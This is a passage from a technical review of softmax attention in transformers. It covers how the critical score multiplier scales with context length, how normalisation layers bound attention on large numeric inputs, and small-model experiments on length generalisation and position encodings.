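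exp(−(β − √(2 ln n))²/2)

This is tiny when β is well below the critical multiplier, √(2 ln n), and reaches 1 when β equals it. The critical multiplier is 3.7 for 1,024 tokens and 5.3 for a million.

Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant Attention*, derived a factor of the same form by instead looking for scores that keep total attention the same across length scales. Assuming that each score is Gaussian, they obtained a multiplier that varies with position t as √(log t).

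### Why the laws differ

The table compares how much each law raises the multiplier between 1,024 and 1,048,576 tokens, which doesn't depend on the missing constants.

| Assumption about the competing scores | Critical multiplier grows like | Increase from 1,024 to 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian scores | √(log n) | 1.4 times |
| All competitors equally far behind | log n | 2 times |
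| Random keys on a sphere, d = 33 | n^(1/16) | 1.5 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 5 | n^(1/2) | 32 times |

These results do not contradict one another. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between log n and √(log n) to the gaps between the top scores, which stay constant in their model but shrink in the Gaussian one. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* likewise treats the three laws as evidence that the right scaling depends on the geometry of the scores. The law that grows fastest in the limit can also grow more slowly than the others over practical lengths. In proportional terms, the law for d = 33 grows more slowly than log n until about 9 million tokens, and faster after that.

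Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, found a rule that covers any set of scores. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose scores lie within t of the highest, including the leader itself. Relative to the leader, each of these tokens has an exponential of at least e^(−βt), so together they outweigh it whenever N(t) · e^(−βt) is much larger than 1. The critical multiplier is therefore the largest value that

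ln N(t) / t

takes over all gaps t. Hayase and Karakida proved that when the multiplier falls far short of this value, the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero. When it far exceeds this value, the entropy goes to zero, so a single token has all the weight.

In the simplex, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = 1 − ρ, so the rule gives ln n/(1 − ρ), which is exactly the threshold of Chen and colleagues. For Gaussian scores, N(t) grows roughly like exp(t√(2 ln n)), so the rule gives growth of order √(log n). On the sphere, about n · t^((d−1)/2) keys lie within t of a perfect match, so the rule gives growth of order n^(2/(d−1)).

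When the multiplier is too small, attention spreads over the tokens whose scores are close to the highest. If only two tokens nearly tie and the rest score far lower, the weight splits between those two. Attention flattens over many tokens only if the number of tokens near the top score also grows with n.

### Estimates from trained heads

Hayase and Karakida's rule needs only a list of scores, so they could apply it to trained models. They expressed the critical multiplier as a power of log n and estimated the exponent, which would be 0.5 for Gaussian scores and 1 for the simplex.

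Researchers tested Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model with a training window of 8,192 tokens, on books and mathematical papers. From the score gaps, they estimated the exponent on log n to be about 2.3 for windows of 16,384 tokens and 1.75 for windows of 32,768. As a separate check, they multiplied the model's scores by different powers of log n and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. The best exponents for the two window sizes were 2.5 and 2.0. Qwen's own scaling rule uses an exponent of 1, and YaRN, another method for extending context, in effect uses 2.

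The other test used a GPT-2-sized model with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The researchers added a learned multiplier for each context length. The multipliers grew with an exponent between 0.35 and 0.46, while the score gaps gave an exponent between 0.52 and 0.69.

| Model | Context length | Exponent from score gaps | Exponent that worked best or that training chose |
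|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 16,384 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 32,768 | 1.7 to 1.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT, 124 million parameters | up to 1,024 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.46 |

The small GPT model is near the Gaussian law and Qwen is well above the simplex law, so neither law describes both. The score gaps in individual heads help explain why. In a representative Qwen head with 32,768 tokens, about four tokens within 0.33 of the top score set the critical multiplier at ln 4/0.33 ≈ 4.2. In a representative GPT head with 1,024 tokens, about six tokens within 1.09 set it at ln 6/1.09 ≈ 1.6. In both heads, a few near-ties determine the multiplier, which resembles the sphere model's close neighbours more than the simplex model's n equal competitors.

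Hayase and Karakida rescaled the same Qwen scores, about 45,000 sets, by different multiples of each set's own critical multiplier. Attention was spread thinly across tokens far below the critical value and concentrated almost entirely on one token far above it. The median weight of the top token was about 0.001 at a tenth of the critical value, 0.15 to 0.20 at half, 0.40 to 0.45 at the critical value itself, and about 0.96 at four times the critical value.

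The exponents are much less certain. Each Qwen estimate rests on four lengths spanning a factor of four, over which log n changes by only about 15%. Between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, (log n)^1.76 grows by 29%, but so does n^0.18, which the sphere law predicts for about 12 dimensions. The data are therefore consistent with either a power of log n or a power of n. Hayase and Karakida note that part of the trend behind the Qwen estimates cannot continue indefinitely, because the group of close competitors is already small and can't shrink below two tokens. The GPT results come from one training run per dataset.

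The agreement also concerns how fast scores grow and gives little information about how large they should be. At 32,768 tokens, an exponent of 2 multiplies Qwen's scores by only about 1.3 relative to the training window, and Qwen's default rule multiplies them by 1.15. Both are far below the 4.2 needed to separate the top tokens in the representative head. Qwen predicts text best with many of its heads still on the diffuse side of the threshold, which makes sense if those heads need to average.

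### When the leading token is the wrong one

All these laws concern the weight of the highest-scoring token, whether or not it is relevant. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, examined how the relevant tokens rank. They gave four language models questions that depended on one supporting fact, surrounded by up to about 4,000 tokens of background text. As the background grew, the fact's tokens ranked lower in attention and received less weight.

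The slippage came from the growing number of background tokens. In every model, each one became less likely to outrank a supporting token as the text grew, but more of them did so in total. This falling probability conflicts with mathematical models that draw keys or scores independently, in which each added token has the same probability of beating a given token at every length. In trained heads, the competition seems to grow more slowly than the token count.

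Mudarisov and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of top-ranked tokens a head must keep to retain every relevant one. If K of L tokens are relevant, and each of the others has probability p of outscoring the weakest relevant token, that number is K + (L − K)p. With K = 5 and p = 0.01, the head must keep about 15 tokens when L = 1,000 and 45 when L = 4,000. To hold the number steady as L grows, p would have to fall roughly in proportion to 1/L.

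A larger multiplier doesn't change how the tokens rank. If 40 background tokens score higher than the supporting fact, a large enough multiplier shifts the little weight the fact still has to those tokens.

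## Proofs that large inputs concentrate attention on one token

Scaling up a head's scores sharpens its attention weights, and an unusually large input can have the same effect. A short proof shows that, at any temperature, softmax puts all the weight on one token in the limit if the scores keep growing. In most current transformers, a normalisation layer just before attention stops this growth. Large inputs still cause problems in these models, mainly because the models can no longer tell large numbers apart.

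### Scores multiplied by a growing factor

Suppose one score in a list, r*, is higher than all the others, and we multiply every score by λ. If we divide each exponential in the softmax by the one for r*, the term for r* becomes 1 and the term for each other score rⱼ becomes exp(−λ(r* − rⱼ)/θ), where θ is the temperature. The other terms tend to 0 as λ grows, so the weight on r* tends to 1. *SSA* proves this for positive scores, although the softmax part of the proof requires only that one score be higher than the rest.

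A higher temperature delays the concentration of attention on one token but doesn't prevent it. If two scores of 1.2 and 1.0 are multiplied by λ, the token with the higher score reaches a weight of 0.99 at λ ≈ 23 when the temperature is 1, and at λ ≈ 230 when the temperature is 10.

A second theorem covers the case where one score grows and the rest stay put. If the top score is ρ and the other k − 1 scores are at most 1, those others together get at most

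(k − 1) · exp(−(ρ − 1)/θ)

With 40 tokens and a temperature of 1, this limit is 0.005 when ρ is 10 and 0.0000002 when ρ is 20.

Small models that work on numbers can easily produce such scores. They often represent a number t by the vector tW, where W is a learned vector. Multiplying every number in the prompt by 10 then multiplies every score by 100, so no temperature chosen in advance suits every input scale.

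### A single large query value

Naim and colleagues work out what one attention layer does when the query number x grows and the context stays fixed. The prompt consists of p context numbers x₁, …, xₚ, which include the example inputs and their outputs, followed by x. The layer has no position vectors, bias terms or normalisation, and the query attends to itself as well as to the context.

Under these assumptions, the learned matrices of each head affect its scores only through one coefficient, α. The query's score with context token j is α·x·xⱼ, and its score with itself is α·x². There are three cases:

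- **α is positive.** The query's score with itself grows with the square of x, while the other scores grow only in proportion to x. The head ends up attending only to the query. Once |x| is more than twice the largest context value in absolute terms, the whole context gets a weight of at most p·exp(−αx²/2).
- **α is negative.** The query's score with itself is now the lowest. As x grows towards plus infinity, the smallest context number gets all the weight, and as x falls towards minus infinity, the largest one does.
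- **α is zero.** All tokens get equal weight, but training is very unlikely to produce a coefficient of exactly zero.

The table shows the first two cases for a context of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3.

| Query value | Weight on the query itself, α = 1 | Weight on −0.8, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.99998 |

The heads sum to an output of the form x·a + b, plus a remainder that vanishes as x grows. The vector a depends on the trained parameters and the number of context tokens, but not on the context values. The vector b does depend on the context values, but only on the smallest or largest of them, except in heads with α = 0. To predict a straight line, a model has to multiply x by a slope worked out from the examples, but this layer multiplies x by the same a for every set of examples of the same size.

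However, the layer in the lemma couldn't fit a line at any query size, because without position vectors it can't tell which output belongs to which input. The prompt 1, 2, 2, 4 gives two examples of a line with slope 2 (1 maps to 2, and 2 maps to 4), and the prompt 2, 1, 4, 2 gives two examples of a line with slope ½. Both contain the same numbers, so the layer gives both the same answer. The lemma therefore doesn't show that a large query destroys an ability the layer has with smaller ones.

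Attention still concentrates on one token when position vectors are added, because the query's score with itself still contains αx² and its scores with other tokens still grow only in proportion to x. Heads with negative α still settle on one context token, but the positions help determine which one. The assumption of no normalisation matters more.

### The ceiling from the final normalisation layer

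Most transformers normalise each token's vector once more after the last layer, just before the decoder, the step that turns the vector into a prediction. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's d entries and divides by their standard deviation, which leaves a vector of length at most √d. It then multiplies the entries by learned gains γ and adds learned offsets β. The result can't be longer than

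max|γᵢ| · √d + ‖β‖

whatever the input was. A continuous decoder applied to this bounded region has a largest possible output, so Naim and colleagues conclude that every prediction lies between −B and B for some fixed B. The same holds for RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and the offsets.

With 256 entries, gains of 1, offsets of 0 and a linear decoder whose weight vector has length 1, B is 16. Such a model gets the function 2x wrong for every x above 8. Training can raise B by changing the gains, the offsets or the decoder, but B is finite for every trained model, so none can match a non-constant polynomial over the whole number line.

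The theorem doesn't give the size of B for a trained model, so it can't show whether the ceiling causes the errors at moderate input scales. It also holds whatever the attention layers compute, so it isn't specific to softmax.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) found similar behaviour in networks without attention in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They trained small networks on one-dimensional curves and tested them outside the training range. Networks without LayerNorm continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while networks with a single LayerNorm at any position quickly levelled off. For a straight line, continuing the trend is correct, but the researchers value the levelling off because it prevents extreme outputs in settings such as robot control.

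They also prove that, for infinitely wide fully connected networks trained to convergence, a single LayerNorm bounds the expected output at every input. The bound depends on the training data. The guarantee requires assumptions about how training chooses the parameters, because some parameters that fit the training data equally well give arbitrarily large outputs.

### Normalisation before attention

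GPT-style models also normalise each vector just before every attention step, so the lemma's argument fails at the start. If a number t has the vector tW, LayerNorm divides out the size of t and keeps only its sign. Apart from the effect of the small stabilising constant, 0.1 and 1,000 reach the attention head as the same vector.

Adding a position vector p makes the input to LayerNorm tW + p, so the normalised vector depends on t. As t grows, tW outweighs p and the sum's direction approaches that of W. *NuTime* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2023) derives the same limit for a number that passes through a linear layer and then LayerNorm, with the layer's bias vector in place of p. It concludes that the output carries no information about a number far larger or far smaller than a scale set by the bias.

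If W and p are equally long and at right angles after LayerNorm subtracts their means, the angle between the normalised vector and its limit is arctan(1/t) for positive t.

| Number t | Angle from the limiting direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45° |
| 2 | 27° |
| 10 | 5.7° |
| 20 | 2.9° |
| 100 | 0.57° |
| 200 | 0.29° |

The angles for all positive numbers fall within a 90-degree range, and the first few numbers take up most of it. As the query's number x grows, its first-layer score with itself therefore approaches a constant instead of growing with x², and its scores with the other tokens also approach constants. The limiting attention weights may be concentrated or spread out, depending on the trained matrices.

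This is compatible with the measurement that the effective context size fell to about 1.8 when the query left the training range. In the example, moving from 1 to 9 turns the vector by 39 degrees, into directions that may not have appeared in the head's training. Moving beyond 9 can turn it by only another 6 degrees, so the concentration should level off.

Different large numbers also become hard to tell apart. The vectors for 1 and 2 are 18 degrees apart, but those for 100 and 200 are only 0.29 degrees apart. The largest score gap a head can create between them shrinks by about the same factor, roughly 64. If the head could give 1 and 2 scores that differ by 5, its scores for 100 and 200 could differ by at most about 0.08, which would split the weight between them 52 to 48. So when a prompt contains several large numbers, normalisation can spread attention more evenly among them, the opposite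 of what the softmax theorem predicts for unnormalised scores.

#### Why predictions stop following the examples

Normalisation before attention also affects the prediction. Each attention or feedforward step reads normalised vectors, so it can add only a bounded amount to a token's vector, but the residual connections carry the original xW through the network unnormalised. Just before the final normalisation, the query's vector is therefore xW plus a bounded remainder, and the examples affect only that remainder.

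For a very large x, the final normalisation reduces this vector to a fixed one in the direction of W. Whatever the examples are, the prediction approaches one fixed number as x tends to plus infinity and another as it tends to minus infinity. Naim and colleagues observed such limits in their trained models. Their theorem proves that predictions have a ceiling, but not that they converge to particular values, and they use the lemma for models without normalisation to help explain the convergence. The argument from residual connections gives the same result for models with normalisation and applies to any attention function whose output is a weighted average.

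Without the final normalisation and with a linear decoder, the prediction can grow with x, but its slope for large x is the same for every set of examples. The example outputs reach the query's position only through attention, which takes normalised vectors as input, so their total effect is bounded however large they are, even without a final normalisation layer. The model therefore can't follow outputs that grow without limit while the query stays the same. This may partly explain why retraining without that layer didn't restore accuracy in the regression experiments.

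### Continuous values and number tokens

These arguments concern models that turn a number's value directly into a vector. Researchers use such models for regression, tables, time series and scientific data, where scales vary widely. Lin and colleagues give the example of temperatures between −30 and 30 degrees Celsius and altitudes in the thousands of metres.

The usual remedy is to rescale the data first. Using one mean and standard deviation for a whole dataset fails for series on another scale, and rescaling each series separately removes its level and spread, which may be informative. *NuTime* instead represents each number at nine scales, from 0.0001 to 10,000, and combines the results, so that at least one scale responds to the number's size.

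Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023), in *xVal*, built a language model for scientific data that replaces every number with the same token and multiplies that token's vector by the number's value. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, point out that this method has to map all inputs to the range −5 to 5, because otherwise normalisation interferes with the vector's size.

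One experiment by Golkar and colleagues fits this account. Removing the normalisation layer before the first feedforward step left the average loss unchanged at 0.0068. They attribute this to the numbers in their temperature data being small enough for normalisation to act almost linearly. Their model also predicted unseen parameter values better than models that read numbers as text, but those values lay in gaps between the training values, so the result provides little evidence about larger scales.

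Ordinary language models read numbers as text. A tokeniser splits each number into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has a fixed vector. A larger number therefore becomes more tokens, or rarer ones, instead of a vector with larger values. A 15-digit number takes 15 tokens if each digit is a token, or 5 if the tokeniser groups digits in threes. The proof that scores stay bounded for a finite vocabulary applies, so a larger number can't push the scores beyond limits fixed by the trained parameters.

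*SSA* argues that concentration can also affect text, because token vectors in a corpus of web pages differ considerably in length. But those lengths are part of the trained model, and writing a larger number in the input doesn't increase them.

Kreitner and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with absolute values from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Almost all the models made no errors when finding the smallest or largest number in a list, sorting lists or placing a number in the right interval. Multiplication and division were much harder. Without long reasoning, no model scored above 60% on a measure of how many leading digits were correct, and the models that did better used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for one calculation. Large values alone didn't make these models fail. Similarly, a fine-tuned LLaMA model in *SSA* handled large numbers in a list but not lists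 longer than those in its training data.

When Golkar and colleagues used a text encoding in which numbers varied in token length, the model learned to estimate a number's size from its token count. It treated 0.030, which this encoding writes as the unusually short 3E-2, as larger than 0.1.

### Inputs that point in new directions

Inputs can also fall outside the training distribution without getting larger. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyse a one-layer softmax model with a single head and no normalisation. Every input is one of K orthogonal unit vectors, and its label is the value of a random linear function. The head predicts an average of the example labels, weighted by comparing the query with each example input. After training, it puts most of the weight on examples whose input is identical to the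 query, so the model looks up the answer instead of working out the function.

Deng and colleagues then replace the K inputs with K new ones, also of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and derive an exact formula for the error, which depends on how the new vectors line up with the old ones. If every new vector is at right angles to every old one, all the scores are equal and each new input gets a weight of 1/K. The prediction is then the average of the labels, which they class as no better than random guessing. With K = 4 and labels of variance 1, the mean squared error is 0.75.

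Weights can also be uniform when the new vectors span the same space as the old ones, if the query points in the average direction of all the training inputs. The head then scores every example equally. Small rotations away from the training inputs do little harm.

The failure here is flattening, which larger inputs would not cause. With K = 4 and the training target that Deng and colleagues use in their simulations, the formula gives the matching input a weight of 0.88 after training. Doubling the norm of every input multiplies the scores by four and raises that weight to 0.99999. This improves the prediction, because the correct answer is the label of the matching example alone.

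## Small-model experiments with longer sequences

Researchers often study longer sequences by training very small transformers from scratch, so that they know exactly which lengths the model has seen. A large language model learns from text of varied lengths and kinds, so its failure on a long input could have many causes. With a small model, a researcher can limit the training inputs to 16 items, generate as many as needed, and retrain the network dozens of times with one part changed. If the order of the items doesn't affect the answer, the model also needs no position encoding, so unseen positions can't cause its errors.

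### Finding the largest item

Veličković and colleagues gave their model sets of items, each with a priority (a random number between 0 and 1) and one of ten classes. The model had to predict the class of the item with the highest priority, so random guessing was right 10% of the time. A small feedforward network turned each item into a vector of 128 numbers, one attention head took a weighted average of these vectors, and a second feedforward network predicted the class from that average. The model had about 120,000 parameters. The researchers used a single head so that its weights would show directly which items the prediction relied on.

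Training took 100,000 steps on sets of 5 to 16 items. The test sets had the same distribution of priorities and differed only in size. The accuracies are averages over ten training runs, and the last column follows from the uniform distribution of the priorities.

| Items | Accuracy | Average distance between the two highest priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 0.059 |
| 32 | 97.1% | 0.030 |
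| 64 | 94.3% | 0.015 |
| 128 | 89.7% | 0.008 |
| 256 | 81.3% | 0.004 |
| 512 | 70.1% | 0.002 |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 0.001 |
| 2,048 | 35.7% | 0.0005 |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 0.0002 |
| 8,192 | 15.7% | 0.0001 |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 0.00006 |

Accuracy declines steadily with set size and is close to chance at the largest size. The attention maps show the weights on the 16 highest-priority items in each of 32 random sets. In sets of 16, nearly all the weight is on the highest-priority item. As the sets double in size, the weight spreads to the items ranked just below it and eventually approaches an even split.

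Spread-out weights lead to wrong answers because the average then mostly reflects how many items belong to each class. Suppose 100 items with values near the maximum share the weight equally. Each of the ten classes then has about ten items, give or take three. The true maximum adds only one to its own class's count, which is usually too little to outweigh the random imbalance among the other 99 items.

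The last column of the table shows why this task is especially hard for softmax. Larger sets have more competitors, and those competitors are closer to the top, as with random keys on a sphere. If scores rise smoothly with priority, the number of items within a given distance of the top score grows in proportion to the set size n. By Hayase and Karakida's rule, the multiplier on the scores must then also grow in proportion to n. From 16 to 16,384 items, n grows by a factor of 1,024, whereas log n grows by a factor of only 3.5. This may partly explain why adaptive temperature gained less than four points at every size.

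### Drowned out or outranked

A head can miss the maximum by giving the right item the highest score but too little weight, or by giving a wrong item the highest score. Reading only the top-scoring item, which amounts to a temperature of zero, distinguishes these errors because it removes only the first.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, ran this test on a replication of the maximum-finding model. At 4,096 items, the model was right on 17.6% of sets with softmax and on 36.3% when it used the same trained weights but read only the top-scoring item. Flattening accounted for some of the errors, but on nearly two thirds of the sets the wrong item had the highest score.

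The networks ranked items wrongly because they added a small fixed offset to the score for each class, which made an item's priority look slightly higher or lower than it was. Within each class, the score rose correctly with priority. Across 20 trained networks, the offsets were between 0.0019 and 0.006 on the priority scale, about a tenth of the usual distance between the top two items in a set of 16 or fewer, so training rarely penalised them. At 4,096 items, the offsets were 8 to 25 times the usual distance. They predicted each network's accuracy under top-item reading to within half a percentage point.

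In other tasks, nearly all the errors come from drowning out. Mohsenvand also tested attention layers on the card game SET, where three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour or shape, is the same on all three or different on all three. Each layer scored every pair of cards on the table to decide whether any pair completed a set with a card in hand. Layers trained with 8 cards on the table (28 pairs) fell to 72.0% accuracy with 364 cards (66,066 pairs). Reading only the highest-scoring pairs restored accuracy to 99.8% with the same weights.

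In SET, a wrong pair always differs from a right one by at least a fixed margin, however many cards are on the table. In maximum-finding, added items fall closer and closer to the maximum, so a ranking error too small to matter in training decides the answer. A drop in accuracy on longer inputs is therefore not enough to show that softmax diluted the right item's weight across the others. The exact split between ranking errors and dilution at 4,096 items is also uncertain, because accuracy in Mohsenvand's replication was up to 18.5 points below the published curve at some sizes.

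### Inputs that are rare at the training length

Longer inputs can also contain cases that were very rare in training. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers without position encodings to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. Depending on their random initial parameters, the models that sorted perfectly at that length used either only the first attention layer or both layers. Only the models that used both could also sort longer lists.

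The one-layer solutions failed on runs of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in scrambled order, even in short lists, so adding tokens can't be what breaks them. Close values are rare in a random list of 16 numbers but common in longer lists, and when a list contains the whole vocabulary, every number is one away from the next. However, at eight times the training length, the first layer put a weight above 0.04 on more tokens in the one-layer solutions (8.7 on average) than in the two-layer solutions (3.1).

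The pattern reversed when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, and the models that used one layer generalised better. The two-layer solutions failed when many values were close to the minimum, which happens more often in long lists.

In the sorting task, small changes to the scale of the initial weights determined which solution the networks learned. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26% of 100 runs learned to use both layers. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to 0%. All these networks used ordinary softmax, so a failure in one trained model is weak evidence about what softmax allows. However, no number could appear twice, so the test sequences were never longer than the vocabulary size, and the results don't show that the better solution, which uses both layers, would work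 at arbitrary lengths.

### Shrinking attention outputs

Flattening also changes what the next layer receives. In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) studied the head's output instead of its weights. For a fixed query, they considered how much one component of the output vector varies across random inputs. Their proposition is that this variance falls to zero as inputs get longer, if the tokens are independent draws from a finite vocabulary and their value vectors average zero.

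The reason is that an average of many random things hardly varies. If the values are independent with variance σ² and the weights don't depend on them, the output has variance

σ²(a₁² + … + aₙ²)

which is σ² divided by the effective context size. With equal weights it is σ²/n, so an input 100 times longer gives an output with a tenth of the standard deviation. The published proof mishandles the terms that pair up different tokens, but the conclusion is still true, even when the values don't average zero. Both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax average are sums over independent tokens, so by the law of large numbers their ratio settles on a constant.

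Li and colleagues checked this in Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters. They measured the standard deviation of one component of the first layer's attention output over 100 inputs at each length n. For random tokens without position encoding, it fell roughly as 1/√n, as predicted. It also fell clearly for random tokens with position encoding and for ordinary sentences, where the tokens aren't independent. They say the effect is present in frontier models, but the measurement covers one component in one layer of one small model, and it doesn't measure whether the predictions got worse.

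They trained the maximum-finding network and a dictionary-lookup network on up to 16 items. In dictionary lookup, each item has a key, drawn without repetition from 16,384 possible keys, and one of 64 values. The network receives one key and must return its value, so guessing is right 1.6% of the time. They trained each network with and without LayerNorm directly after the attention output. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 100 runs.

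| Items | Maximum, no LayerNorm | Maximum, LayerNorm | Lookup, no LayerNorm | Lookup, LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| 256 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| 1,024 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 67.6 | 71.7 |
| 4,096 | 44.2 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 44.1 |
| 16,384 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 17.8 | 22.4 |

LayerNorm helped consistently, but by at most about six points. Rescaling each output to a standard size without LayerNorm's learned gains and offsets also helped on maximum-finding, by up to three points, which supports the idea that output size is part of the problem.

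The first column shows a rerun of the experiment by Veličković and colleagues with the same architecture and hyperparameters, but accuracy at 4,096 items is 44.2%, compared with 22.6% in the original. Mohsenvand's figure for what should be the same experiment is 17.6%. Accuracy declines steeply in all three, but the results differ too much for any of them to be a reliable estimate of how fast.

### What rescaling the output can recover

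*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies the set complement task, which does not require sharp attention. The model reads a list of distinct tokens and must spread its prediction evenly over the tokens that are not in the list.

They analysed a one-layer model whose attention weights are all equal. Each token in the list contributes a vector that lowers the model's prediction score for that token, marking it as used. Attention averages these marks, so in a list of length s each mark shrinks to 1/s of its size. They prove that if a trained model scores free tokens more than C above used ones at lengths 1 and 2, and the marks meet one further condition on their size, then the gap is more than 2C/s at every greater length s. Free tokens therefore still score higher than used ones, but the guaranteed gap shrinks as the list grows. With C = 10, the guaranteed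 gap is 1 at length 20, which makes a free token at least 2.7 times as likely as a used one. At length 100, the guaranteed ratio is only 1.2.

The proposed remedy is to apply RMSNorm to the attention output. If the marks of different tokens are orthogonal, the average of s of them has a length proportional to 1/√s. Scaling this average back to a fixed length therefore leaves each mark at 1/√s of its original size instead of 1/s. At sequence length 100, a mark keeps a tenth of its strength instead of a hundredth.

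Dividing by the output's length leaves the attention weights just as flat, but brings the signal back towards the size it had in training. So in this task flat weights weaken the information without destroying it, and the rest of the model, which learned from stronger signals, processes it incorrectly.

Rescaling can recover much less in maximum-finding. When n items have equal weights, the maximum contributes 1/n of the output, and the random imbalance among the other items is of order 1/√n. Normalisation enlarges both by the same factor, so the imbalance still obscures the correct class. Rescaling also can't stop outputs for different inputs from becoming more alike, and Li and colleagues found that the variance of individual components kept falling even with LayerNorm. Their normalised models also had somewhat sharper attention maps on long inputs. Since LayerNorm was present during training,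 some of its benefit may come from better attention scores.

Zsámboki and colleagues compared four placements of the normalisation layer, using 1,000 random choices of training settings for set complement and 100 for each of the other tasks:

- **Set complement.** With nine tokens in the vocabulary, models that normalised the attention output generalised to longer lists when they had trained on lists of at least three tokens. Normalising both before and after attention worked from two.
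- **Maximum-finding.** Normalising the output gave higher accuracy more reliably, and the advantage grew with length.
- **Nested brackets.** Two-layer transformers learned to continue strings with eight kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep, from examples of up to 700 tokens. Those that normalised the output did better on longer strings.
- **Tomita languages.** These are simple rules for strings of zeros and ones. Under one rule, an odd run of ones must be followed by an even number of zeros, and normalising before and after attention helped on strings of up to 460 tokens after training on up to 100. Under the other rule they tested, the placements made little difference.

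They report each model's best checkpoint from training, so the results show what a design can achieve more than what a developer would get without long examples for choosing a checkpoint.

The usual normalisation layer before the next attention step can't restore the attention output's size relative to the token's old vector, which hasn't shrunk. The residual connection has already added the two together, so the layer can only rescale their sum.

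### From small models to large ones

Small models can show that a mechanism is enough to cause a failure. The SET layers had the right ranking but still failed, and the set complement model lost confidence even though equal weights were correct for its task. Either effect would be hard to isolate in a model with hundreds of heads.

The lengths at which small models fail don't carry over to large language models, which train on thousands of tokens at a time. Training on longer inputs changes these lengths substantially. When Li and colleagues trained on up to 256 items, dictionary lookup without LayerNorm reached 77.8% accuracy at 16,384 items, compared with 17.8% after training on up to 16. Large models also have more layers than the one or two in these experiments, which gives them more chances to correct a weak signal or narrow the search before a later head acts. Gatmiry and colleagues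 leave open whether large models trained on natural data also learn different solutions by chance.

The tasks also differ. A number in a text often takes up several tokens, so a head that put all its weight on one token would miss part of it. Veličković and colleagues give this as the reason the temperature rule they fitted to the maximum-finding model didn't work on an already trained Gemma 2B. A large model can also break a problem into written steps, which the small models can't do. Mohsenvand gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra questions from eight textbook algorithms without tools. On inputs of 64 items, it answered 63 of 64 questions exactly, writing thousands of tokens per answer on the graph problems. However, 64 items is a modest length even for small models, and the one-head network still found the maximum 94.3% of the time at that length.

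## Experiments that separate flattening from unseen positions

The maximum-finding models needed no position encoding, but most tasks depend on order. In those tasks, a longer input adds unseen positions and distances as well as extra tokens, and the proofs cover only the flattening of attention weights caused by the extra tokens.

### Position encodings past the training length

If training sequences have at most 16 tokens, a learned absolute encoding's vectors for later positions are never used in training, so they receive no gradient. They keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large parameters. A sinusoidal encoding computes its vectors from a fixed formula, so every position has one, but the model has not been trained to use the later ones.

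RoPE makes the positional part of a score depend only on the distance between query and key, because the two rotations cancel except for their difference. A token three places back is therefore treated the same at position 10 and at position 10,000. Distances that never occurred in training are harder to handle because RoPE rotates different pairs of numbers in each vector at different speeds, and the slow pairs reach new angles on longer inputs. If a pair needs 50,000 tokens for a full turn, training on 8,192 tokens covers angles up to 59 degrees, while an input of 16,384 tokens produces angles up to 118 degrees. The fast pairs complete many turns during training, so longer inputs give them no new angles.

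Other relative encodings handle new distances differently. ALiBi's penalty grows with distance, so tokens at new distances get larger penalties than any in training. The encoding of T5, a Google language model, learns one adjustment for each range of distances and puts all long distances into the last range. New distances therefore get a trained value, but the model can't use it to tell a distance of 200 tokens from one of 20,000.

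### Copying a token from a fixed distance

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* tests these differences with a retrieval task, in which the model must copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. Each sequence is made of random symbols from a vocabulary of 20, so guessing is right 5% of the time. The models have one attention head and were trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens.

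| Model | Distance to copy from | Accuracy at 16 tokens | Accuracy at 48 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute, softmax | 1 | 1.00 | about 0.07 |
| RoPE, softmax | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| RoPE, softmax | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RoPE, no softmax | 2 | 0.96 | 0.07 |

The accuracy of the model with absolute positions dropped to near chance at the first unseen length. With a strong penalty on parameter size, its attention stayed near position 13 (counting from 0), where the correct token is in a 16-token sequence at distance 2. Stretching the trained position vectors over the longer input, or reusing the last one, left accuracy at chance.

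The RoPE head put its highest average weight at the right distance in every run and at every length, but that weight shrank as inputs grew longer. At distance 2, it fell from 0.83 at 12 tokens to 0.69 at 48. The decline follows the weight formula, 1/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average weight on the other tokens divided by the highest weight. The line fitted for distance 2 predicts a weight of about 0.13 at 1,000 tokens. So the rule transfers to longer inputs, but flattening gradually weakens it. With vectors of only 16 numbers, accuracy at 48 tokens was 0.41.

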